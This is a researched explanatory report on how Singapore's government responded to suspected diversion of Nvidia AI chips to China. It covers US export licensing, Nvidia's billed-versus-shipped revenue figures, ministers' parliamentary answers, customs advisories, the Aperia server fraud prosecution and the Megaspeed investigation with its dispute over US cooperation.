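# Singapore's government on AI chip diversion and US export licensing

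## The February 2025 answers on Nvidia's sales and on whose export controls Singapore enforces

Singapore's trade is worth about three times its gross domestic product, and thousands of international companies run regional or global operations from the city-state. Since early 2025, US officials and members of Congress have suspected that some companies there help advanced AI chips reach China in breach of US export controls. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, the American market leader. Singapore's government has replied that the sales figures behind the suspicion are misleading, and that it punishes fraud but has no duty to enforce another country's export controls. Ministers set out that position in parliament on 18 February 2025, and the government has kept to it since.

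### US chip controls and the DeepSeek suspicion

An export control requires a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods to certain places or buyers. In 2022 the US began requiring a license to send Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to stay outside the limits, and in October 2023 the US tightened them to cover it. The requirement also applies to any server or circuit board that contains a restricted chip. Since October 2023 it has covered sales to the offices outside China of any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. Nvidia told investors in February 2025 that it had received no licenses to ship the restricted products to China.

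At that time a sale to a Singapore company with no Chinese parent needed no such license. Anyone trying to get round the rules could therefore use diversion, in which a local company orders the chips, names itself or another harmless firm as the user, and sends them on to China. Transshipment, moving goods through a port on their way to another country, is lawful, and Singapore does so much of it that a diverted server is hard to pick out from the rest of the cargo. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the US published in January 2025, would have required licenses for Nvidia's main data center chips worldwide, but the US government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, according to a later Nvidia filing. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced another rule, which requires a license for advanced chips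 going to Singapore. According to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), the rule also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, and exempts companies with a US headquarters or parent if they meet reporting requirements.

The suspicion became public because of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that matched the best American ones in some respects and, DeepSeek said, had cost far less. Bloomberg Law's *US Probing If DeepSeek Got Nvidia Chips From Firms in Singapore* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that US officials were looking into purchases through third parties in Singapore. Reuters gave a similar account of a Commerce Department inquiry. According to Fox Business' *US reportedly investigating whether China's DeepSeek used restricted AI chips*, Reuters also described organized chip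 smuggling out of Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

On 29 January John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to Michael Waltz, then President Trump's national security adviser. They said Singapore had supplied 22% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter. They argued that "countries like Singapore" should face "strict licensing requirements" unless those countries showed they were willing to crack down on transshipment to China.

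Their case against Singapore rested on that percentage. The only chips they named as DeepSeek's were the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China without a license, and the H800, which it could sell there until October 2023, so neither had to be routed through another country. They acknowledged that most of the shipments had gone to users outside Singapore and took this as a sign of transshipment, but it could equally mean that the goods had never entered Singapore.

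The committee pressed the wider charge for at least another year. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report* (2025) cited reporting that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, some of them under US controls. A January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) to the Commerce Secretary repeated that DeepSeek ran on restricted chips. These claims are about which chips DeepSeek has, not how it got them.

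### Billed to Singapore, shipped elsewhere

The government first replied on 1 February, when the Ministry of Trade and Industry (MTI) issued its *Press Statement on Whether DeepSeek Gained Access to US Export-Controlled Chips* (2025). MTI relied almost entirely on Nvidia's account. It quoted the company's filing that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant", and relayed Nvidia's explanation that many customers used Singapore entities to buy chips for products bound for the US and other Western countries. It also relayed Nvidia's assurance that there was no reason to think DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. MTI itself said that it expected US companies to obey both US controls and Singapore law, and that its agencies would keep working with American ones.

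By 18 February the government had made its own checks. Tan See Leng, the Second Minister for Trade and Industry, gave the result in response to parliamentary questions (PQs), in the ministry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025). Tan said that goods Nvidia sold and physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of its overall revenue, and that the rest of what it billed to Singapore entities involved no shipment into the country.

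The dollar figures are in two Nvidia filings, the *Segment Information* for the period to 27 October 2024 and the annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

| Period | Nvidia's total revenue | Billed to Singapore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $27.0 billion | $2.3 billion | 8.5% |
| Year to January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $6.8 billion | 11.2% |
| Quarter to October 2024 | $35.1 billion | $7.7 billion | 21.9% |
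| Nine months to October 2024 | $91.2 billion | $17.4 billion | 19.0% |
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $23.7 billion | 18.1% |

The 22% and the 1% both refer to the quarter to October 2024. One percent of that quarter's revenue is about $351 million, so if Tan is right, at least $7.3 billion of the $7.7 billion in goods billed to Singapore was delivered elsewhere. Nvidia put shipments to Singapore at under 2% of revenue for the full year. This doesn't contradict Tan, because it is a higher limit and covers a longer period.

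The gap arises because Nvidia at the time assigned revenue to the country where it billed the customer. Suppose an American cloud company buys chips through a subsidiary in Singapore for a data center in Texas. Nvidia invoices the subsidiary, and the chips travel from a factory in Taiwan to a server assembler and then to Texas. Nvidia records the full amount as Singapore revenue, though none of the chips entered Singapore. A company spokesperson said in The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs and Singapore laws* (2025) that the filings give "bill to" and not "ship to" locations.

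Still, Nvidia's billings to Singapore rose about tenfold in two years while its total revenue rose about fivefold, and the US was tightening its export controls during the same period. Diversion could explain that growth, but so could American cloud companies buying more through their Singapore offices, and the billing figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The best evidence for the government's account is probably Nvidia's report for the quarter to July 2025. In it, Nvidia disclosed that US-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders, by revenue, for controlled data center chips and systems that it billed to Singapore in the first half of that fiscal year. But this is Nvidia's own figure, and it covers months after Washington had started asking questions, while the suspicion was about 2024 and earlier.

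Nvidia no longer reports Singapore revenue separately. Since late 2025 it has sorted revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, and its *Segment Information* of February 2026 recalculates earlier years the same way. This raises US revenue for the year to January 2025 from $61.3 billion to $77.5 billion, which fits the government's explanation. But it also raises revenue from China, including Hong Kong, from $17.1 billion to $25.0 billion. Companies headquartered in China, and not only Western ones, must therefore have been billed elsewhere, for at least $7.9 billion. Nvidia does not say how much of that went through Singapore entities, and much of it may have been for products that needed no license.

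### What the 1% leaves out

Tan's 1% figure is for products "sold by Nvidia". Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, distributors and system integrators, which sell them on to the cloud companies, enterprises and public bodies that use them. If Nvidia delivers chips to a server maker's plant in Taiwan, and the server maker sells a finished server to a company in Singapore, Nvidia records no revenue from the second sale and ships nothing to Singapore. Read literally, the 1% excludes servers that other companies sell with Nvidia chips inside. Customs may well have had import data on such servers, but neither minister gave a figure for them.

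The omission matters because US controls apply to the whole server. It also matters because Singapore charged three men with fraud later that month. According to the law firm Reed Smith, prosecutors allege that the men lied to two server suppliers about where the machines would end up.

Tan's 1% figure also misses diversion in which the goods never land in Singapore. A Singapore company can order servers for delivery to a third country and have someone there send them on to China. Settling such a case would require information about the buyer, which Tan's figure doesn't provide. Nvidia's 99% figure provides some, but only for its own direct billings in 2025.

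Although $351 million in three months is a small share of Nvidia's revenue, it buys a lot of hardware. Tan said that these goods were "mainly" in use in Singapore, by major enterprises and the government. Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, also named "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, as users. The figures rule out the idea that a fifth of Nvidia's output was passing through Singapore's port, but they don't rule out diversion of some hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of goods, the scale on which a smuggler would probably work.

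### Whose export controls have force in Singapore

The rest of the ministers' answer was about law. The ministry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025) has the fullest version of it, along with Balakrishnan's replies.

The answers first described the controls Singapore enforces. The Strategic Goods (Control) Act of 2002 governs the transfer and brokering of listed goods and technology. The list follows four international arrangements: the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Singapore also enforces UN Security Council restrictions. Anyone who exports or transships listed goods without a permit, files false documents or brokers a deal without authorization can face criminal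 penalties. These controls are multilateral, meaning that many states have agreed on them.

A control that one country imposes by itself does not bind Singapore, and Tan gave the US chip rules as an example. Balakrishnan argued that any of some 200 countries could issue its own export measures, and that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce them all. On this account, a trader who truthfully declares a shipment of H100s from Singapore to China may break US law without breaking Singapore's, unless the goods also meet a technical specification on Singapore's own control list.

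Tan said that the government still expects every company operating in Singapore to "take into account" foreign controls that apply to its international business. Answering a follow-up from the MP Joan Pereira, he went further, saying companies were expected to "abide by" such controls. He didn't specify a penalty for failing to do either.

Tan said Singapore will investigate and act under its own laws if a company uses dishonest means to evade controls that apply to it. Balakrishnan put the onus on the company and listed evasion, deception and false declarations among the things the government would not tolerate. Singapore can therefore penalise lying about a shipment, but prosecutors who cannot prove a lie may have little basis for a case. This gap is narrower in practice because the US expects sellers to find out who their buyers are, so a buyer who means to divert the goods will usually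 have to deceive someone. The gap remains where a seller asks no questions or where the lie was told outside Singapore.

Singapore's cooperation with Washington also has limits. Tan said that Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators "where appropriate, and to the extent our law permits", and that there were existing arrangements with US agencies to look into companies of interest. Balakrishnan described a process that starts when a trading partner raises a concern, and neither he nor Tan promised to search for diverted chips without a complaint.

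Both ministers insisted that the same rule held for every trading partner. Balakrishnan said this was because a small trading state depends on multilateral rules and has to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". The argument has some force, because a government that enforced unilateral US controls would find it awkward to refuse a similar request from China, which has such controls too. In February 2026, the MP He Ting Ru asked in a single question how the government helped firms cope with US technology restrictions and with Chinese export controls on rare earths. In the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026), Gan Kim Yong, the Deputy Prime Minister and trade minister, cited advisories, outreach and a business grant, and did not distinguish between the two countries' rules.

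A country with no duty to enforce foreign export controls can still write similar ones of its own, as Malaysia did in 2025 under the same American pressure. Digital Watch's *Malaysia enforces trade controls on AI chips with US origin* describes restrictions on items that were not yet on Malaysia's strategic goods list, as a stopgap while the government considered adding AI chips to it. Singapore's refusal to do the same is a policy choice, and Tan left room for a different one when he said that the country does not "currently" have an obligation to enforce foreign controls.

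### Jamus Lim's criticism

Jamus Lim, an opposition MP, had addressed his questions to the foreign ministry, but they were redirected to MTI. He asked in writing about the foreign policy reasons for Singapore's stance on chip re-exports since 2023, and how the government planned to repair any damage to its credibility in Washington. He also asked about Tier Two, the middle group of countries in the AI Diffusion Rule.

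As transcribed, he told the chamber that Nvidia's revenue for the nine months to October 2024 was $91 billion, with about $7 billion from Singapore and $12 billion from China, and concluded that Singapore accounted for around 20%. But $7 billion is under 8% of $91 billion. It matches Singapore's figure for the last quarter alone, while the other two numbers cover nine months. Singapore's nine-month figure was $17.4 billion, which is 19% of the total and, as he said, more than China's.

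Lim thought the billing reflected "legitimate accounting practices" that business hubs often attract, and he did not allege smuggling. But he complained that such a lopsided headline figure invites action from Washington whatever the reason for it. He asked whether the foreign ministry had known of the imbalance, whether facilitating transshipment was good or bad for the national interest, and whether the ministry had any formal way to give input on MTI's trade decisions.

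Balakrishnan replied that he was not sure what Lim meant by imbalances. He called the pattern "par for the course" for a global headquarters city, and saw nothing unusual in 22% of sales being booked in Singapore and 1% being physically delivered there (*Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). He said Singapore wanted to be useful to other powers without letting them or profit-seeking companies make use of it.

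This defends a practice that Lim had already accepted as legitimate, but does less to address his worry about how it looked from abroad. Three weeks before the debate, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had cited the 22% figure in support of licensing, which is the sort of reaction Lim had in mind. Balakrishnan did not say whether a formal mechanism between the ministries existed. Lim confused the issue by speaking of transshipment. Goods that never enter Singapore are not transshipped there, and the government's power over them comes from its power over the companies that order them.

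### The advisories of April and June 2025

Pereira had asked whether the government would issue guidelines for industry. On 4 April, MTI and Singapore Customs issued them in Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) on export controls for advanced semiconductors and AI technologies. Companies "must" act transparently and comply with applicable laws. Only this requirement carries a penalty, and it restates laws already in force. Companies "should" also stay informed about other countries' export controls and take them into account. They are "encouraged" to run a compliance program that includes checking customers and end users and watching for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, and to consult lawyers where necessary.

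The trade journal WorldECR, in *Singapore warns against chip export control circumvention amid regional concerns* (2025), called the level of warning unprecedented. The warning changed little in law. Reed Smith's lawyers read it as leaving the authorities with no obligation to enforce other countries' unilateral controls, and Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies* describes it as reiterating the need to comply.

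A more technical change four days later had more practical effect. Reed Smith reports that on 8 April Singapore Customs updated a separate circular to require traders to declare the country of final destination, and they may no longer rely on the consignee's address on the invoice. Traders already had a duty to declare truthfully, but one sending servers to China through a Malaysian consignee would now have to name China or make a false declaration to Customs.

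The 9 June circular, which MTI and Customs published with the ministry's *Trade Compliance* (2025), covers the origin of goods. Traders may declare Singapore as the country of origin only if the goods meet set criteria, such as at least 25% local content for a product manufactured there. Repacking or simple assembly does not count. A wrong declaration may be an offence under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, which both predate the circular. Customs had investigated close to 690 cases involving origin rules or certificates since 2020. Origin matters mostly for import duties, so the June circular has less to do with chips than the April one, although it repeats that businesses should consider other countries' regulations. In August 2026 Customs charged a company and three people over an alleged scheme to disguise the origin of bedding and other goods bound for the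 US, according to the ministry's *Oral reply to PQ on preventing illegal transshipment and false country-of-origin declarations* (2026).

In October 2025, Singapore Customs addressed chips again in its *Advisory* (2025) on permit applications. It told traders to give the brand, model, supplier and end use of their goods, stop using generic descriptions, and bear the April advisory in mind. Customs expected "better visibility of the cargo flows through Singapore" as a result. This suggests its earlier records were not ideal for finding servers containing restricted chips, which is another reason for caution about how much the February 2025 checks could have caught.

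## The server fraud prosecution

On 26 February 2025, police began arresting people over servers that had passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia. Eight days earlier, Tan had told parliament how few Nvidia chips were physically delivered to Singapore. The resulting prosecution is the main test of the government's claim that it punishes dishonesty even where it has no duty to enforce foreign export controls. The charges are all allegations. By mid-November 2026, they covered five people and six companies, up from three men initially.

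### The raids and the first charges

The government says the case began with an anonymous tip-off. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), the tip was about servers, possibly containing Nvidia chips, that were going to Malaysia and perhaps on to an unknown final destination.

The police and Singapore Customs raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records. The Singapore Police Force's announcement, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025), reported that 22 people and companies were under investigation. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) later confirmed that one of the companies was Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing firm. Customs opened its own inquiry into possible offenses under the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports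 and Exports Act.

On 27 February prosecutors charged three men with fraud by false representation, which means dishonestly making a statement known to be false or misleading. Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, both Singaporeans, were chief executive and chief operating officer of Aperia Cloud Services, a local technology company. Prosecutors accused them of conspiring to defraud a server supplier, and accused Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, of separately defrauding a supplier.

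### Shanmugam's briefing of 3 March

K. Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and law, explained the case to reporters the following Monday. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), he distinguished what the documents established from what investigators suspected.

He stated as fact that Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, had supplied servers containing chips to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know how many servers there were or whether they had stayed in Malaysia. He said there was some basis for assuming they had gone elsewhere, but he would not speculate, even when a Bloomberg reporter asked directly about China and DeepSeek.

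He described other points only as things the authorities had "assessed", namely that there may have been false statements about the servers' final destination and that the servers may have contained items under US export controls. On Nvidia, he said that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and that he could not be more definite. Some press reports were less accurate. Chua (2025), in *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, reported him as saying that the servers "likely" contained controlled items, but his word was "may". The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025) said the authorities had not addressed whether the chips were controlled, although he had addressed this.

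Shanmugam also called the case "unrelated" to speculation about evasion of US chip controls. This is hard to reconcile with his own assessment that the servers might hold controlled items and that someone might have lied about where they were going. He probably meant that the investigation began separately and rested on Singapore law, because his next sentence called it an independent Singapore investigation. But "unrelated" is too strong a description of the facts. A buyer might hide a resale for commercial reasons, but the obvious reason to hide the destination of a server containing restricted chips is to avoid US controls.

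He was firmer about who had prompted the investigation, saying that the tip-off did not come from any country and that the US had made no request in the matter. Outsiders can't check the first claim, and because the tip was anonymous, it may mean only that no government identified itself as the source. American pressure could still have mattered without a request. The US government's interest in Singapore middlemen had been in the news for a month, which would give any police force a reason to take such a tip seriously.

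Singapore then asked the US for documents, because the suppliers had US links, and asked Malaysia whether the servers had been moved elsewhere. Shanmugam said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders" and would need this information to investigate and potentially prosecute. He also offered to support any American investigation if the servers contained controlled items. The ministry later complained about the help it got from Washington.

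Malaysia's trade ministry announced its own inquiry the same day. On 25 March the minister, Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said the ministry was working with the police, the customs department and the communications regulator, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Nvidia AI chip fraud case under probe* (2025). He promised to tell the media of any developments but gave no findings. The inquiry was also about whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, a narrower question than the one Singapore needed answered.

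A Nikkei Asia reporter asked whether Singapore would tighten its laws on moving chips and servers. "The issue is not with the law," Shanmugam replied. He said that the laws existed and needed to be enforced, and that no country could police an international chain of sales alone. He did not rule out changing the law if more facts emerged.

### The March hearings and the US$390 million

On 6 March prosecutors identified Dell as the supplier in the charge against Wei and Woon, and added a charge over Supermicro. According to Chua, the two men had allegedly promised Supermicro that the goods would be transferred only to the authorized consignee or end users. Li was charged under the Computer Misuse Act over access to a bank account that he allegedly used to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life.

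By the time of the hearing, investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, and were still asking banks for statements and foreign police forces for evidence. Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, objected to keeping Li in custody, arguing that the bank statements and overseas inquiries did not involve his client. The prosecutor replied that there was a risk of collusion, saying that Li, his wife and a nominee shareholder of a company in the case were closely associated. The judge extended Li's custody by another eight days.

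A week later the prosecution gave figures for the case. *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025) reports that about US$250 million related to Wei and Woon, and US$140 million to Li. Prosecutors believed that Wei had received a dividend of at least S$10 million and Woon a bonus of at least S$1 million. Wei's lawyer, Shashi Nathan, told Reuters that he wanted proof of the transactions' value. The court offered bail of S$1 million to Li, S$800,000 to Wei and S$600,000 to Woon.

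The US$390 million covers whole transactions, not just the chips, and equals about 0.3% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2025. So the case doesn't contradict Tan's statement that deliveries to Singapore were under 1%. That figure may not have included the servers, because Dell and Supermicro had supplied them.

### What prosecutors must prove

Shanmugam cited section 424B of the Penal Code, and later police statements confirm that the fraud charges are under that section. Parliament passed the section in 2019, but it took effect only on 28 July 2023, about three months before the earliest statements in the case.

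The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) links the section to the scandal over Libor, a benchmark interest rate that banks had manipulated with false submissions. It was hard to identify victims of the manipulation or to show that they had relied on the lies, so Singapore created two offenses that depend on what the offender did rather than its effect on a victim. Section 424B applies to contracts for goods or services, and section 424A applies to fraud not directly connected to such a contract.

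For the server charges, prosecutors must show that the accused fraudulently or dishonestly made a false representation. They don't have to show that a supplier believed it or that it was material, meaning important to the supplier's decision. Rajah & Tann's *New Penal Code Offence* (2023) says that a materiality test would have turned attention back to the victim.

Shanmugam gave reporters a different definition, describing fraud as making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have. That is closer to the older offense of cheating, which requires that the deception induce the victim to do something, according to Lawplayer's *Penal Code 1871 s 415*. He cited the right section, but his definition would require prosecutors to prove more than the section does. If a salesman at a server maker guessed that the buyer was lying and sold to him anyway, a cheating charge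 could fail because the lie deceived nobody, but a charge under section 424B could still succeed.

Fraud law covers conduct that Singapore's export controls don't. If a seller following US rules asks who will use the servers and the buyer dishonestly gives a false answer, the buyer commits an offense in Singapore, whether or not the chip is on Singapore's control list. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison, a fine, or both.

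Shanmugam tied the offense to false representations made "within Singapore". A fourth executive was charged over the alleged deception of the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V., which should make the link to Singapore easier to establish.

A promise about who will use a server is partly a statement about the future, and this may be the main dispute at trial. The Penal Code's definition of a representation, which Lawplayer reproduces, includes statements about the speaker's own state of mind. A buyer who says "we will be the end user" while already planning to resell has therefore made a false representation, but a buyer who meant it and later changed plans has not. The ministry also said that the offense does not cover genuine business mistakes or contract disputes without dishonesty.

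Prosecutors need to show only that the named company was never going to be the servers' end user, not that any server reached China. The final destination still matters as evidence of what the buyer intended. If the servers left for a Chinese customer soon after they arrived, under a sale already arranged, the defense would find it hard to argue that the plan had changed. A Chinese customer would also give the buyer a motive to lie, because a supplier that knew about the customer would probably have had to refuse the order. If the servers are still in a Malaysian data center, the statements about the end user may still be false, but the motive for lying is less clear.

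There is also some confusion about who was deceived. The charges say it was the suppliers, but when the Wall Street Journal's reporter asked Shanmugam what the false representation was, he said that customs declarations about the servers' ultimate destination might be inaccurate, in which case "our agencies would have been defrauded". None of the charges that the police set out in 2026 accuses anyone of deceiving the agencies in this way. One possible reason is that, before the Customs circular of April 2025, a trader who declared "Malaysia" as the destination because the invoice had a Malaysian address may have had a defense.

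### The charges of 2026

In May 2025, prosecutors asked for a 12-week adjournment, citing the case's complexity, and the judge gave them eight weeks (Alkhatib, 2025, *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*). On 2 April 2026, they charged a fourth person, Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of Aperia International. She allegedly conspired with Wei and Woon between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell falsely that Aperia International would be the end user, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

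The case became much larger in July, when the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) named Asus, a Taiwanese computer maker, as a third supplier and announced the first charges against companies. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, along with two companies that had acquired servers from Aperia International.

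| Accused | Role | Fraud charges | Other charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Chief executive, Aperia group | 8 | 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 | 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | 8 | 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 | Fraudulent trading, computer misuse, and abetting a director's lack of diligence |
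| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 | None announced |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 | None announced |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 | None announced |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 | None announced |
| Shi Bingzhe | Officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial | None announced | 41, over money laundering by the two companies |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired servers from Aperia International | None announced | Money laundering |

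The charges against Li also changed. Prosecutors had first said that he named Luxuriate Your Life as the end user. They now allege that in November 2023 he told Supermicro that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that it would keep the servers and lease them to others. The leasing claim matters more for chip controls, because renting out computing power is an ordinary business and a supplier might well find that explanation reassuring.

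The money laundering charges against the Aperia executives cover roughly S$43 million in alleged criminal proceeds, if none of the sums overlap. Prosecutors allege that Wei put about S$38 million into a house worth S$55 million and that another S$3.2 million went through his bank accounts. The charges against Woon and Lim involve about S$1 million each. The police have barred the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The court raised Wei's bail to S$1.25 million, according to CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* (2026).

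Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest every charge. Their lawyers described the transactions as commercial deals that had to comply with several countries' rules, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account (quoted in Alkhatib, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The US changed its chip rules repeatedly in this period, which could help a defendant who says he misunderstood what he was allowed to export. The changes seem less useful as a defence against these charges, which depend on whether the buyers told the truth about who would use the servers. A buyer can say who will use the servers without knowing any export law, although confusion about what "end user" meant might affect whether he was dishonest.

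Shi's case extends the prosecution to people further down the supply chain. AsiaOne reported that Superphi, where Shi was a director, and NJ Global Financial, where he was chief operating officer, acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. The police say he had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. AsiaOne described the charges as consenting to fraud, but CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) describes them as consenting to money laundering by the two companies. CNA's version fits the penalty AsiaOne gives, up to 10 years in prison and a S$500,000 fine per charge, which is the penalty for money laundering.

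If the servers themselves count as proceeds of crime, prosecutors can charge a company that bought them from a middleman, even if it never spoke to Dell and so had no occasion to lie to it. They would still have to prove the original fraud, and the 917 servers may help them do so. If Aperia International was passing on servers that it had promised to use itself, prosecutors could show that it broke its promise without any evidence from Malaysia or the US, though they would still need to show that it never meant to keep it.

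The new charges give some support to Shanmugam's view of the law, since prosecutors have charged both the buyers and their customers under existing legislation. Detection looks weaker, because the alleged false statements to suppliers ran from November 2023 to February 2025, the month of the raids, and authorities learned of them only through an anonymous informant.

As of mid-November 2026, there were no reports that any of the accused had pleaded guilty or been convicted. A pre-trial conference for Wei and the Aperia companies was set for 14 August. In July, The Edge Singapore reported that Li had not indicated how he would plead.

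## The Megaspeed investigation and the dispute over cooperation

Singapore's police began investigating Megaspeed International and other companies in February 2025. By late November 2026, there were no reports that either Singapore or the US had charged Megaspeed with a crime. The case tests the Singapore government's promise to work with foreign investigators. Singapore says it asked Washington for help and got little. Washington doesn't mention the requests in its published account.

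### What Megaspeed is and what US authorities suspect

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company, meaning it rents out the computing power of servers. According to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026), it dates from 2023, when the Chinese gaming company 7Road spun off a Singapore subsidiary. In 2019, 7Road had bought a cloud business from Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who later ran Megaspeed. The spin-off may have mattered because the US license requirement covered Singapore companies with a Chinese parent.

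The same article cites a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Megaspeed helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese businesses. That would be about 19 times the value of the transactions in the server fraud prosecution. Neither government has confirmed the figure.

News reports in October 2025 revealed that US authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese customers get chips covered by US export controls. Megaspeed says its business is "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The case became world news in November 2026, after reports of an affair between Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Some US authorities also suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies.

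### The ministry's account of 12 November 2026

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs (MHA) published a chronology on 12 November 2026. It begins in February 2025, when the police and Singapore Customs started investigating several companies and their officers over possible false declarations about server purchases. The police investigated Huang because she was Megaspeed's chief executive, chairperson and one of its key controllers, not for espionage.

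On 24 June 2025, officials from BIS, the US export control agency, carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed with Huang present. Such verifications check that delivered exports are at the location and with the party listed in their paperwork. MHA says the check was voluntary and was how Singapore first learned of US interest in Huang or the company. The police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport because she was not based in Singapore and they wanted to ensure she would attend.

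On 7 July, the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which handles prosecutions, met US authorities. They complained that the server maker Supermicro was giving them only limited cooperation, and asked for help getting more. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the US Justice Department and the FBI. MHA said Singapore had still received "limited information or assistance" about the company.

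In February 2026 the police, in consultation with the Attorney-General's Chambers, concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed any offense over the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. On 26 February they returned her passport, which they had held for eight months, and she left that day.

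MHA did not say what Huang had told the police. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that she was a director and managing director from March to November 2023. If she held no directorship after that, she could have pointed to company records that understated her importance.

The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

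### Why Singapore's own records were not enough

The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. The police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, contrary to what the companies had declared. Singapore's records can show what a company declared and that its cargo left, but not what happened to the cargo in Malaysia. A form declaring Malaysia as the destination looks the same whether or not the trader plans to send the servers on to China.

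MHA therefore said that the police had to check the declarations against records from where the servers came from and where they ended up. A supplier's files might contain serial numbers and the buyer's statements about who would use the servers. Records from Malaysia might show whether the servers were still in a data center there.

The Aperia prosecution probably depends less on foreign evidence than the Megaspeed investigation does, because prosecutors can cite the servers that other companies acquired from Aperia International. MHA describes no similar resale by Megaspeed, and the suspected lie is about where the servers went.

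MHA described the unanswered requests to the US in one paragraph and the finding of insufficient evidence against Huang in the next, without quite saying that the first caused the second. Koh makes the connection explicit, reporting that the authorities cited limited information from the US and other jurisdictions. This explanation is plausible, but MHA gave few details of what it had asked for and did not say what Malaysia had supplied. Malaysia's response matters at least as much as Washington's, because the servers went there and Malaysian officials could have looked for them. Without knowing what Malaysia supplied, outsiders can't tell how far Washington was to blame for the lack of evidence.

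### The American account

US agencies said little at first. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*, reports that the FBI did not respond to questions about cooperation and that the State Department had nothing to add. The Justice Department referred the newspaper to its March 2026 announcement of the arrests of Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two other people. US prosecutors accuse them of sending about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to China through a front company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

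The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), released five days after MHA's account, gives more detail. According to the statement, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct or indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out the check at Megaspeed and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

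The two governments agree that the check took place in June 2025 and that Huang was there. The dates they give for the start of their investigations are also compatible, since each could have opened its own without telling the other. But if both accounts are right, the US had been investigating Megaspeed for more than five months before Singapore found out. During that period, in March 2025, Singapore was asking the US for documents for its wider server investigation. Whether Megaspeed came up then is not public.

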